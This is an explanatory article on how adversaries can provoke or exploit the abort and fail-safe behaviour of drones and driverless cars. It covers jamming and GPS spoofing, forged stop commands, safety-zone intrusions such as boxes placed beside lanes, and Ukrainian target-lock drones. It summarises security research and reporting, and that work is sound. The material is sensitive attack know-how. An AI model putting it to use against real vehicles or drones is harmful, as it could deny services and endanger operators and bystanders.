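# How adversaries exploit the abort behaviour of autonomous systems

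## Abort rules and how they can be turned against a system

An abort is the ending or suspension of a mission, by rule or by command, before it has reached its goal. Delivery drones, driverless cars, mobile robots and guided weapons all have abort rules. These systems stop, turn back, land or ask a person when a sensor reading, lost radio contact or an obstacle suggests that continuing would be dangerous. The rules are needed for safety, but an opponent who can produce the conditions for an abort can use them to end the mission, and can do so without damaging the machine. This is a form of mission denial, an attack that keeps a system from doing its task without having to destroy it.

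### One abort, step by step

Parcel drones are a convenient example because two operators publicly describe their procedures. Amazon's MK30 drone carries up to five pounds and delivers within about 7.5 miles of its base, according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

An abort starts with **evidence**, which is anything the drone measures or receives, such as wind, battery charge, position, camera images, reports of other aircraft, or the presence or absence of a radio signal. Evidence is different from the hazard it may indicate. For example, a lost link is the loss of the radio connection between an uncrewed vehicle and its operator. The drone can't tell from the missing signal alone whether the cause is a broken antenna, a mast without power or jamming.

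The **abort trigger** is the condition or signal that makes the system abort. Amazon lists sudden high winds or dust, a cell tower outage, unexpected emergency air traffic, and the rare failure of several redundant systems. A false trip occurs when a trigger fires without a real hazard.

The trigger sets off a **fail-safe response**, a preset action such as stopping, hovering, landing or returning to base. Amazon's drone switches from forward to vertical flight along its planned route and descends slowly, while its cameras and radar scan the ground for people, animals, vehicles and poles. According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, its drones can return to their "nest" or land slowly, preferably among trees or in a field. The open-source autopilot PX4 ranks its responses by severity. In ascending order, its manual, *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, lists a warning, holding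 position, returning, landing, stopping the motors and flight termination, which switches off all the controllers and can release a parachute. If two triggers fire together, PX4 takes the more severe response.

The last rule, **resumption**, determines when a system goes back to work. If PX4 is set to return or land after a satellite-navigation failure, it holds position first. If the failure clears during that hold, the drone continues its mission. Once the return or landing has begun, it continues even if the fault disappears. Amazon's rule is stricter. A recovery team fetches the drone from wherever it came down, and it flies again only after a full inspection at base, so a disturbance of a few seconds can take an aircraft out of service for hours.

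The same thing can happen to a whole service. FLYING Magazine's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that Amazon stopped its drone deliveries for more than two months. Amazon's stated reason was that dust could disturb the altitude sensors. It resumed deliveries after modifications, over 5,000 test flights and approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The dust was not an attack, but the case gives a fair idea of how much longer an interruption can last than its cause.

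A degraded mode is a milder alternative to a full abort. The system gives up some functions and keeps the rest, as when a vehicle slows down but carries on.

### Safe, and out of service

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, and availability as readiness for correct service. Security combines availability for authorised actions with confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure of information) and integrity (no unauthorised alteration of the system). An abort gives up availability to protect safety. When an adversary causes the abort, the system may remain entirely safe while its security fails, because an outsider has decided whether the service runs.

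The same paper defines a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A failure is minor if its harm is about as great as the benefit the service would have provided. A parcel drone that lands gently in a field meets this standard. The paper also defines a dependability failure, which occurs when a system's failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. An adversary who forces a gentle landing on every flight therefore causes a dependability failure and makes the drone useless, even though it is still fail-safe.

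Engineers who design for accidents rely on regularities that an adversary does not have to follow, most obviously frequency. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lost link ends one flight in a thousand. The operator loses 0.1 per cent of deliveries, a worthwhile exchange for a drone that never flies on without supervision. But if somebody can cut the link at will, the accident rate no longer predicts how many deliveries the operator will lose. An adversary can also time the failure for the most valuable parcel or the worst moment, which an accident would hit only by chance. And an accidental fault usually goes away or gets repaired, whereas an adversary can bring it back as soon as the system recovers, as with on-off jamming in Ukraine.

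If two redundant sensors each fail once in ten thousand flights, independently, they will fail together once in a hundred million, so a designer may reasonably treat a double failure as proof of serious trouble and program a drastic response. But Avižienis and colleagues point out that some faults, such as a burst of electromagnetic radiation, cause errors in several components at once. An attacker will look for that kind of fault. Avižienis and colleagues also note that dependability researchers had come to see nonmalicious faults as only part of the problem.

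### Who decides, and what happens when nobody answers

Many abort rules involve a person. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person intervenes. Under full autonomy, it acts without seeking approval or waiting for a veto. A single machine can mix these arrangements. For example, a driverless car may steer itself through ordinary traffic but request help at a junction it cannot interpret. Amazon staff monitor every drone's flight path, but the drone's navigation system can decide to land. This arrangement has a human on the loop if the staff can intervene before the drone reaches the ground.

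People are sometimes slow or busy, so a system that consults them needs a timeout rule for what to do when no answer arrives in time. The holding period in PX4 is one such rule. For most of its fail-safes, the drone hovers or circles for a set time so that the user can notice the problem and take over. If the user does nothing, the preset response follows. The manual suggests a longer delay for long-range flights, so that an intermittent connection does not trigger the response at once. This is a sensible way to handle bad reception, but a jammer can keep blocking the signal until the delay ends.

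A system can also treat silence from its supervisors as permission to proceed. A weapon with a human in the loop should hold fire if nobody replies, while an interceptor with a human on the loop will fire. An attacker who overloads the supervisors so that they cannot answer can therefore stop the first kind of system, or leave the second to proceed without a human check.

### Four ways to provoke an abort

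The first route is **false evidence of a fault**. The attacker changes what a sensor or receiver picks up so that the system responds to a problem that does not exist. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems*, a 2017 paper by Behzadan and Munir, gives the example of forged signals that report nonexistent aircraft and make collision-avoidance equipment change course. The survey *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that counterfeit satellite-navigation signals can make drones drift or land in unauthorised places. Jamming also belongs here because, although the loss of signal is real, the system wrongly treats it as a sign of a breakdown.

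A safety zone is a space around a vehicle, person or site where an intrusion triggers a stop, an avoidance manoeuvre or an abort. In **a real intrusion into a safety zone**, the attacker puts a real object or person into that space instead of faking one. Better sensors don't help, because they would only confirm what is there. Behzadan and Munir describe a similar case, in which a driverless car that has learned never to cross a solid line is surrounded by a ring of solid lines. The lines are real and the rule is sound, but following it keeps the car from leaving the ring.

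**A stop command** makes a system abort without weighing any evidence. Many systems have a kill switch that lets someone outside shut them down or end their mission. Cooperating machines may also accept messages about the state of their shared task. In Behzadan and Munir's drone swarm, an impostor ends the cooperation by announcing that the mission has failed or succeeded.

The remaining route is to **demand human decisions** faster, or in greater numbers, than people can make them. Each request may be legitimate. Robotaxis in San Francisco stalled this way during a power cut, with no attacker involved. An adversary would try to create such a surge of requests deliberately, or arrange a single event that leaves the supervisor no time to think.

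The routes make different demands on the attacker:

| Route | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence of a fault | Which readings or signals count as a fault, and for how long they must persist | What the sensor or receiver picks up during that time |
| Real intrusion into a safety zone | Roughly where the zone lies, and how the system reacts to a breach | A person or object that can get there, and the risk of being hit |
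| Stop command | What a valid command looks like, and whether the system checks who sent it | A channel that reaches the system |
| Demand for human decisions | What makes the system ask, how many people answer, and what the timeout rule does | Enough simultaneous events, or one event that outruns the supervisor |

Much of the knowledge about when a system will abort is easy to get. Manufacturers publish their systems' fail-safe behaviour because customers and regulators need to understand it, and an observer can learn much by watching what a machine does when someone steps in front of it. Controlling the conditions that trigger an abort is usually harder, but the difficulty varies widely, and some methods, such as standing in front of a robot, take no technical skill.

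Attackers can also do the reverse and suppress a fail-safe when a real hazard calls for it, which requires different defences. *Glitch in the Sky* (Hsiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such attacks on the fail-safe logic of a drone autopilot.

### What the attacker gains

At a minimum, an attacker who triggers one abort delays the target until it may resume, which can be enough to make a medical delivery or a military strike fail. If the attacker can repeat the trigger, or if resuming requires a recovery team and an inspection, the delay becomes mission denial.

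A fail-safe response can also make the machine's position predictable. A hovering drone stays in one spot, and a returning drone heads for a place that the attacker may already know. Behzadan (2017), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks*, explains that if a drone hovers when it loses communications, an adversary can first jam the link to hold it in place, then shoot or capture it more easily.

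The attacker's slowest gain comes when operators switch off the protection themselves. Repeated false trips give them good reason to raise the threshold or disable the rule. PX4 lets users set many of its fail-safes to take no action, or tell the autopilot to ignore a lost link in particular flight modes. These options have legitimate uses, and their existence is not evidence that harassed operators use them. But an operator who does so leaves the drone unprotected against the next real fault, without any further action by the attacker.

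### The papers of 2017

MITRE Engenuity's *Open Generation Overview of Security of Uncrewed UAS* (2023) puts the first real attention to drone security at about 2013. The idea that someone might exploit a drone's fault handling is about as old. Behzadan credits it to a risk assessment that Hartmann and Steup published in 2013, and his own paper, from early 2017, states it clearly. Drones, he wrote, typically hover after a temporary fault, return to base after a persistent one and self-destruct after a fatal one such as capture. Detecting a fault triggers the response automatically, so an attacker who can manipulate the detection can choose the response, and fault handling becomes "yet another attack surface". In his worst case, the attacker feeds a military drone the signs of its own capture, and it destroys itself.

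He extended the point to defences against attack. Some drone networks respond to jamming by changing formation. An adversary who watches this happen several times can infer the rule behind it. The adversary can then jam the network so that the evasive manoeuvre turns the drones' antennas away from one another, which cuts links that the jamming did not reach.

Later the same year, Behzadan and Munir put the idea into mathematical form. They write a system's behaviour as ẋ = *f*(*x*, *β*), where *x* is the state of the system, *β* is the state of its surroundings, and *f* is the rule that determines how *x* changes. An attacker can disturb *x* directly, or add a disturbance *λ* to the surroundings so that *f*(*x*, *β* + *λ*) moves the system into a set of states *X*\* that suits the attacker. A provoked abort fits the second form well. *X*\* contains "hovering", "landed" and "parked", and the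 abort rule is part of *f*, which runs as its designers wrote it. In the paper's example, environmental or sensory manipulation creates an apparent emergency, and the drone enters a safe mode, which in many cases means an automatic return to base or an emergency landing.

The paper also defines resilience against an attack as the lowest cost at which an adversary can carry it out. Vulnerability is the inverse of the lowest cost at which the adversary can do the greatest achievable damage, where that cost is at least 1. If cost is the number of disturbances and the greatest achievable damage is the loss of the mission, a drone that turns back after one false signal has a vulnerability of 1, the maximum, and one that turns back only after four separate false signals has a vulnerability of 0.25. Counting disturbances is crude, since four easy ones may take less effort than one hard one, and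 the paper leaves the choice of cost to the context. The measure still fits a sensible design aim, which is to make a false abort hard to cause, since no rule can make it impossible.

Both papers argue from the logic of the rules, and neither tests a provoked abort on a drone or a car. Behzadan listed manipulation of fault detection among attacks that had not yet been investigated, and the case studies in Behzadan and Munir cover power grids, terrorist organisations and machine-learning agents.

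## Lost-link and lost-navigation responses: return to base, hover or land

Most drones depend on two kinds of radio signal that an adversary can block. The link to the operator carries commands to the drone and usually video back, while satellite navigation supplies the drone's position. A drone that loses only the link can still use satellite navigation to fly home by itself. If it loses only navigation, the pilot can still steer, but the autopilot has no position from which to follow a route. A drone that loses both can do little except stay in the air for a while or come down.

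According to DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* (2026), a guide for civilian pilots, cell towers, badly shielded video transmitters, terrain and buildings can all interrupt satellite reception, and the cause is usually not an adversary. Designers chose responses that suit these ordinary faults.

### What each response is for

Returning to base makes sense after a lost link because distance and obstacles often cause the loss, and flying back tends to remove both. It also brings an unsupervised aircraft to a place where the operator expects it. But an adversary can make the drone withdraw just by jamming the link. If the drone flies straight back, its course also points towards the people who launched it, who may be a more valuable target than the drone.

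Hovering suits a fault that may soon pass, since the drone loses only time and battery charge, but it gives an adversary a stationary target. It also depends on a position fix. DroneXL explains that a DJI drone without a satellite or camera fix cannot hold its place or brake by itself, and drifts with the wind. DJI's cameras can replace satellite positioning near the ground, over a well-lit surface with visible texture, but they do not work over water, snow or featureless pavement.

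Landing requires the least information of the three responses, and it prevents a drone from drifting away. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, lands by default when its position estimate fails. It can instead keep flying using its motion sensors, but its documentation gives a realistic limit of 10 to 30 seconds. A drone that lands comes down wherever it is, which may be within the adversary's reach.

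A drone needs to know its position to return home, so one that has lost satellite navigation may be unable to do so. DroneXL cites DJI's warning that a drone told to return without satellite navigation may land on the spot, and DJI advises pilots not to press the return-to-home button in that case. An adversary may therefore make a drone retreat by blocking only its link, or bring it down nearby by blocking satellite navigation as well. This illustrates Behzadan's point that whoever controls the detection of faults can choose the response.

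A lost-navigation response can spoil a mission without looking like an abort. DJI's Mavic 3E and 3T, which surveyors use, limit their altitude when satellite reception is weak. DroneXL describes a survey flight that stays far below its planned height and brings back wrong data without any obvious failure.

The law can also require a predictable response. For class C1 drones, which include models under 900 grams, the European Union (2025) requires a "reliable and predictable method" of recovering a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on others in the air or on the ground. The manufacturer must describe this behaviour in the instructions. The drone must also broadcast the position of its pilot or, failing that, its take-off point, in a form that ordinary mobile devices can receive. This broadcast helps people nearby find out who is responsible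 for the drone, but an adversary may also be able to use it to work out where a returning drone is going.

### Jamming on and off in Ukraine

Jamming can keep some drones circling until they run out of fuel, according to a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", who oversees electronic warfare for the 112th Territorial Defense Brigade, one of the units that help protect Kyiv. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), he says that some Russian drones fly on through jamming, while others head for the last place where they had a stable signal. "We start jamming it, and it turns back," he told the newspaper. When his unit stops jamming, the drone advances again, so the unit can keep it circling by switching the interference on and off.

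This is one unit's account of its own success, with no figures for how often the method worked and no independent check. The mechanism is plausible because it follows from the drone's rule, which is to withdraw when the signal disappears and resume the mission when it returns. The rule is sensible for patchy reception, since the drone backs out of a dead spot and tries again, but it also lets an adversary who controls when the signal drops force the drone to withdraw.

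If a drone turns back whenever it is jammed, a jammer can keep it from its target without damaging it or transmitting continuously. A drone with fuel for an hour and a target 20 minutes away has 40 minutes to spare. But if each burst of jamming drives it back as far as it advanced in the preceding gap, it makes no progress and uses up its fuel, while the jammer has to transmit for only half the hour.

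Under PX4's rule, an aircraft that has begun to return keeps returning, so the first burst of jamming would end the mission, but the operator would get the aircraft back and could send it out again. A rule that lets the aircraft resume its mission preserves some chance of success but could lead to the loss of the aircraft. Delaying resumption would slow the cycle of turning back and resuming, but the aircraft would burn fuel while it waited.

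Not every combat drone has a return rule to exploit. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, are a common example. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* reports that when jamming succeeds, such a drone either crashes or returns to base if it has that capability. A source in the article, identified as Secret, adds that a change in Russian hardware or software can defeat one of his unit's methods overnight.

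Jamming can also affect drones that never enter the jammed area. Secret showed The Kyiv Independent a map of Russian flight paths before and after his unit deployed its jamming system, and said the drones had begun to avoid the position. The longer routes reduce the drones' effective range, so some targets may fall out of reach even if no drone aborts.

### The KAIST experiments

The Ukrainian account concerns a lost link. Noh, Kwon and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, published experiments on lost navigation in *Tractor Beam* (2019). Many anti-drone systems jam an intruder so that it hovers or lands. If the drone is carrying explosives, this fail-safe response leaves it over the site that the defender wants to protect. The researchers wanted to lead such a drone away without crashing it, which they called "safe-hijacking". They assumed that the defender would also jam the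 remote control, so the intruder would be flying on autopilot.

The researchers used spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals, and had government approval to test it on four consumer drones. The manuals for three of them described what happened after the remote-control signal was lost but did not mention whether there was a fail-safe for GPS, the American satellite-navigation system, so the researchers interrupted reception and watched. For the fourth, the 3DR Solo, they could also read the open-source code.

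All four stopped following their routes when they lost satellite reception, and switched to a mode that did not use it. They differed in what they did once a signal came back:

| Drone | Without a satellite signal | After a signal returned | Largest error in the hijacked direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovered, using air pressure to hold its height | Hovered with satellite positioning | About 19° |
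| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovered, using optical sensors | Hovered with satellite positioning | Under 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovered | Resumed its mission | 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Held its height, using air pressure | Stayed in the fail-safe mode until the pilot changed it | Under 9°, in simulation |

The DJI and Parrot drones were vulnerable during recovery because they accepted a counterfeit GPS signal as the end of the fault. The DJI models correct for wind while hovering, so they moved when a false position suggested that they had drifted. The Parrot drone responded to a false position by trying to return to its route, although it had not left it. Noh and colleagues flew each of these three drones ten times and could steer all of them. They concluded that the recovery procedure "was designed without considering GPS spoofing".

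The Phantom 4 used a second satellite system besides GPS, which made the attack harder but did not stop it. Once the attack succeeded, the drone followed the false directions more precisely than the older Phantom 3, probably because its extra sensors made it more stable.

The Solo behaved differently because its fail-safe did not end by itself. While the fail-safe was active, the drone ignored all satellite signals, real or counterfeit. To hijack it, an attacker had to avoid triggering the fail-safe by keeping the counterfeit position consistent with the drone's own motion sensors. Noh and colleagues showed this hijack only in simulation.

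The ranking changes if the attacker only wants to stop the mission. The Parrot drone resumed its task when reception returned, but the other three stayed put until a pilot gave them a new order, which a jammer could block. The Solo's strict recovery rule therefore protected well against theft of the aircraft but not against mission denial.

Noh and colleagues point out that reflections from buildings cause many false alarms in cities, so a drone that started its fail-safe at the slightest inconsistency would keep interrupting ordinary flights. They argue that a terrorist would face the same difficulty and would also need a drone that tolerates brief errors. Their case for safe-hijacking depends partly on that tolerance. The argument is reasonable for drones that navigate mainly by satellite, but weaker for those that have another way to find their position.

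Later drones were harder to take over. Noh and colleagues had already moved a DJI Mavic Pro in the direction they intended. In 2022, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues tested popular DJI and Autel models in a controlled chamber for *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*. The drones remained vulnerable, but to gain full control an attacker had to adjust the false signals carefully in real time. Stopping a drone is much easier than steering it, so this result offers little reassurance to an operator worried about mission denial.

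Civilian receivers still have trouble telling a true signal from a false one. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds that authenticated satellite signals remain largely unavailable to civilian operators. It also mentions spoofing that interfered with US Customs and Border Protection drone missions near the Mexican border. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, proposes combining the fail-safe consistency check that most drones already have with a receiver that searches for the genuine signal underneath the counterfeit one. The drone could then recover its true position instead of giving up satellite navigation.

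### The disputed capture of the RQ-170

In 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, an American reconnaissance drone, but how it did so is in doubt.

An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran fed the drone false coordinates while it was flying itself back to its base in Afghanistan, so that it landed in Iran as if it were near that base. If the claim is true, Iran exploited the drone's return-to-base response. GPS World's *drone hack* calls the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to counterfeit. Some experts have conjectured that Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civilian ones. That would have worked only if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back from military to civilian signals, which GPS World also presents as conjecture.

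Research papers have nevertheless cited the claim as an example of a successful attack. *UAV GPS attacks experimental analysis* (2024) names GPS spoofing as a critical attack on drones and in the next sentence cites the RQ-170 as one of the most serious cases. The evidence does not support that much confidence. The conjecture is still useful to a designer, whether or not it describes what happened in 2011, because an adversary has a reason to jam the primary signal if the backup is easier to forge.

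### Flying on without the signal

While a delivery company can tolerate a drone that occasionally turns back, a military unit has little use for drones that turn back whenever the enemy transmits. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have therefore looked for ways to keep their drones flying.

One way to stop jamming from triggering a lost-link response is to send commands and video through a fibre-optic cable that the drone trails behind it, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The figure does not cover the rest of the Ukrainian military.

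A drone that loses its satellite signal can still work out its position by comparing camera images of the ground with pictures stored on board. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the Geran, Russia's long-range attack drone, uses this method. According to The Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's military intelligence agency has documented such a system on a recent variant, the Geran-4. Ukrainian researchers have also recovered a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, which may help the drone navigate without satellites, but they have not confirmed its function or whether Russia could deploy it widely.

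Researchers at a defence ministry institution that takes captured drones apart estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can make further changes after two or three (*Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, The Kyiv Independent, 2026). On these estimates, a method that exploits one fail-safe may be out of date soon after it is ready.

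With target lock, the operator marks a target in the video image, and software on the drone then tracks it and corrects the course. If jamming cuts the link during the approach, the drone continues to the target instead of crashing or turning back. The link can also fail without enemy action. The Hornet strike drone, for example, can lose its satellite connection when it dives steeply or manoeuvres hard, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of a Business Insider interview.

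### How common target lock is

The 2026 reporting shows that target lock is in regular use but does not give the share of drones that have it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator and now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have it. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports his explanation that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes pilots who fly by hand until software takes over for the last stretch. The Kyiv Independent reports that some Russian Gerans can pursue a target that a pilot has selected, even after jamming cuts the link.

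According to Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology platform, hits with AI guidance in the final approach have risen tenfold since the start of the year, as reported in the news agency RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). Brave1 and the defence ministry also ran the first large test of such systems against moving ground targets. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked on from more than 500 metres away and had to hit the target with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, with two hits in no more than three attempts, and were recommended for procurement.

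Brave1 gives no starting figure for its claimed tenfold rise, so the number of hits could still be small. The share of drones with target lock is also unknown, because UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) gives a planned output of about 8 to 9 million but no count of drones with the function. The test is good evidence that several suppliers can make target lock work under set conditions, but weaker evidence of how it performs in smoke, against decoys or on a street full of similar vehicles.

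### What the operator can no longer stop

Target lock lets a drone continue an attack that jamming would otherwise have ended. While the link works, the operator who approved the target stays "on the loop", watching the approach and able to steer the drone away if a civilian comes into view or the target turns out to be something else. Once the link fails, the drone carries out the rest of the attack under full autonomy, and the operator can no longer call it off.

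The defender's jamming therefore no longer stops the weapon, and it cuts off the operator, the one person who could have called off the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover the 500 metres in the Brave1 test, which is long enough for a person to step out of a doorway.

Operators could never fully depend on this late veto, because they were already losing the signal near the target. A jammed drone without target lock may crash anywhere, so one that reliably hits the marked target could be less dangerous to bystanders. That depends on how often operators see a reason to break off in the last seconds, and none of the reporting on target lock includes a count.

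Making the drone break off whenever the link fails would restore the operator's veto, but it would also let the enemy end every attack by jamming again. RBC-Ukraine reports that soldiers will decide whether to use the automatic guidance on particular missions. They can then leave it off where civilians are likely to be near, although they would have to predict this before the attack instead of judging what is in front of the drone.

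A drone that loses its link earlier in a mission has to do more of the work alone. Target lock does not help if jamming begins before the operator has found a target. One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an alternative in which the operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone searches for the target itself. He also warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without contact could endanger civilians or friendly forces.

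Zhluktenko maintains that people remain meaningfully involved in every system now in use, especially in choosing targets. The human role is less clear in Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, followed planned routes with the help of AI and had warheads that would activate automatically on detecting their targets. People had chosen the bases and planned the routes, but on that account software made the final identification of an aircraft.

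## Intrusion into a safety zone: collision buffers and closed airspace

A safety zone makes a machine's behaviour depend on where other people are, so an adversary can stop it without jamming its links or sensors. If a robot must stop whenever something comes within ten metres, anyone who can walk that close can stop it. Cars, airliners, airports and rocket ranges all have such zones, and armed forces apply a related rule when civilians are close to a target.

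Designers enlarge a safety zone to gain braking time and to allow for measurement errors, but a larger zone also helps an intruder. Doubling the radius of a circular zone quadruples its area, so an intruder can trigger a stop from more places and from twice as far away. More people will also wander in by accident, which makes a deliberate intrusion harder to recognize.

### An empty lane that counts as blocked

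The effect is easiest to calculate for driverless cars. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied behavioural planning, the part of the software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. They suspected that developers would make it too cautious, because a single fatal crash can badly damage a company. They looked for situations in which ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, would make a car abandon a planned manoeuvre even though its way was clear.

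The study's hypothetical attacker cannot tamper with the car and must leave the road ahead clear. Without the second restriction, the results would mean little, since a car that stops for a box in its lane is behaving correctly.

The main example comes from version 5.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo starts with the full width of the lane and subtracts space around stationary obstacles. It keeps a 0.4-metre buffer between the car and the nearest edge of each obstacle, on both sides. If the remaining width is less than the car's width, Apollo treats the lane as blocked.

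The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. With an object just outside the lane on each side, the calculation is:

2.7 m − (2 × 0.4 m) = 1.9 m

The car stops because Apollo's default width for it is 2.11 metres, even though the lane is empty and has 59 centimetres to spare. On a single-lane road the car has no other way round, so it stays stopped.

More generally, if *w* is the width of the lane, *b* the buffer and *v* the width of the car, objects outside the lane can stop the car when *w* < *v* + 2*b*. With Apollo's figures the limit is 2.91 metres, so most wider roads are not affected. Autoware, another open-source driving system, used a buffer of 1.2 metres, and Wan and colleagues found that the attack could stop it on single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide, compared with 3.6 metres for a typical motorway lane. Autoware's larger buffer kept the car further from obstacles but exposed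 it to this attack on far more roads.

### Testing for too much caution

A needless stop is harder to recognise in a test than a collision, because somebody has to specify when the car should have kept going. Wan and colleagues did this with what they call planning invariants. Each invariant defines a driving situation, conditions for the surrounding objects, and what the planner should do as long as those conditions hold.

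When a car is following a lane, for example, stationary objects must be off the road. Pedestrians must be off the road too, and show no intention of entering it. Other vehicles must be following the car or be irrelevant to its path. If *C*(*x*) means that object *x* meets the condition for its type, the invariant is:

*C*(*x*) for every object *x* → the car does not stop

The researchers based the conditions on ordinary driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook, so a planner that stops while every condition holds is more cautious than good driving requires.

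The testing tool PlanFuzz generates objects at random and moves any that break the conditions to the nearest permitted position. It then runs the planner and measures how close the code came to a decision to stop. In the lane example, boxes that leave 2.2 metres of usable width come closer to triggering a stop than boxes that leave 2.5 metres, although the car drives on in both cases. PlanFuzz keeps the arrangements that come closer to a stop and varies them. It took 46 seconds on average to expose a flaw. Without the closeness measurement it took about four and a half times as long, and an ordinary software-testing tool found nothing in 24 hours.

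The team tested two substantially different versions of Apollo's planner (3.0 and 5.0) and one Autoware planner. They found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, and the other caused an emergency stop.

| Driving situation | What set off the flaw | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane (Apollo and Autoware) | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
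| Following a lane (Autoware) | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes (Apollo) | A car following close behind | No lane change, so the car may never arrive |
| Using the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction (Apollo, two flaws) | A vehicle or object in front of the obstruction, or an object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Crossing at traffic lights (Apollo, two flaws) | A pedestrian standing off the road, or one leaving the junction | Permanent stop, or an emergency stop that may become permanent |
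| Crossing at a stop sign (Apollo) | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |

The stop-sign flaw involves the rule for resuming. At a four-way stop, Apollo waits for every vehicle and bicycle that arrived earlier to leave. It looked for waiting bicycles so far outside the lane that it counted some parked beside the road. A parked bicycle never leaves, so the car waits indefinitely. Apollo had timeout rules for such waits, but the test setup bypassed them.

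The researchers ran three of the flaws in a full driving simulation, more than ten times each. The Autoware car stopped about ten metres short of the boxes and was still there half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. They also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a car park, between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, and recorded its sensor data. When they ran Autoware on the recordings, it chose to stop in every frame. No driverless car stopped on a public road in these experiments, but the recordings show that the flaw does not depend on the simulator's perfect measurements.

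One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from wide buffers or from pessimistic assumptions about what other road users would do, and these are harder to fix. A smaller buffer would remove the false blockage, but it might let the car hit something. Wan and colleagues suggest a buffer that depends on speed, since a slower car needs less room, but they leave the design to future work.

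### What is known about newer planners

These results are for software from 2022 and earlier, and all three planners followed hand-written rules. Wan and colleagues considered planners that learn from data experimental at the time. Researchers have since attacked several learned driving systems, but mostly by deceiving their cameras rather than by putting harmless objects beside the road.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three driving agents from 2021 and 2022 in CARLA, a driving simulator. A printed pattern on the road, designed to make the agent's machine-learning model brake, stopped all three. Patterns designed to steer the car off course were much less successful. Two of the agents had fixed rules or controllers that kept the car on its route even when the pattern misled the model. Those rules compare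 the car's direction with the route, so they do little to prevent a stop. Wong and colleagues conclude that stopping attacks often work across different agents, while steering attacks need more tailoring.

However, the attacker in this study needed a copy of the model. When the researchers replaced the calculated pattern with random noise in a test on one agent, the car kept driving. Stopping these agents therefore took more expertise than leaving boxes beside Apollo's lane.

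A brief deception may not be enough either. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians whose clothes carried a disguised pattern that a camera could mistake for a stop sign. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and two who stood still also failed. Two who walked along with the car brought it to a full stop in up to half the runs, because the false sign looked larger and stayed in view for longer. Since the car was responding to a false sign, the experiment does not measure how much room a learned planner leaves around a real pedestrian.

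Another group of attacks distorts the car's map of the road. Some cars use learned models to draw this map from camera images as they drive. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that two such models tend to draw the left and right sides of a road as if they matched. At a fork, the model may draw a straight edge across the turning, which leaves the planner no route into it. One model misread about a third of the asymmetric scenes without any attack. In tests on recorded driving data, roadside interference blocked up to 44 per cent of targeted routes, and it also produced false maps on a real test vehicle. Additional training on asymmetric roads reduced the problem. The result resembles the lane-change flaw in Apollo, since the car keeps moving but cannot take the turning it needs.

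An error in the map sometimes changes the journey only slightly. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), images designed to add false road boundaries moved the planned path of a separate learned driving model, about which the attacker knew nothing, by about 0.45 metres on average. The paper attributes the model's partial resistance to its use of several successive frames, which dilutes an error in any one of them.

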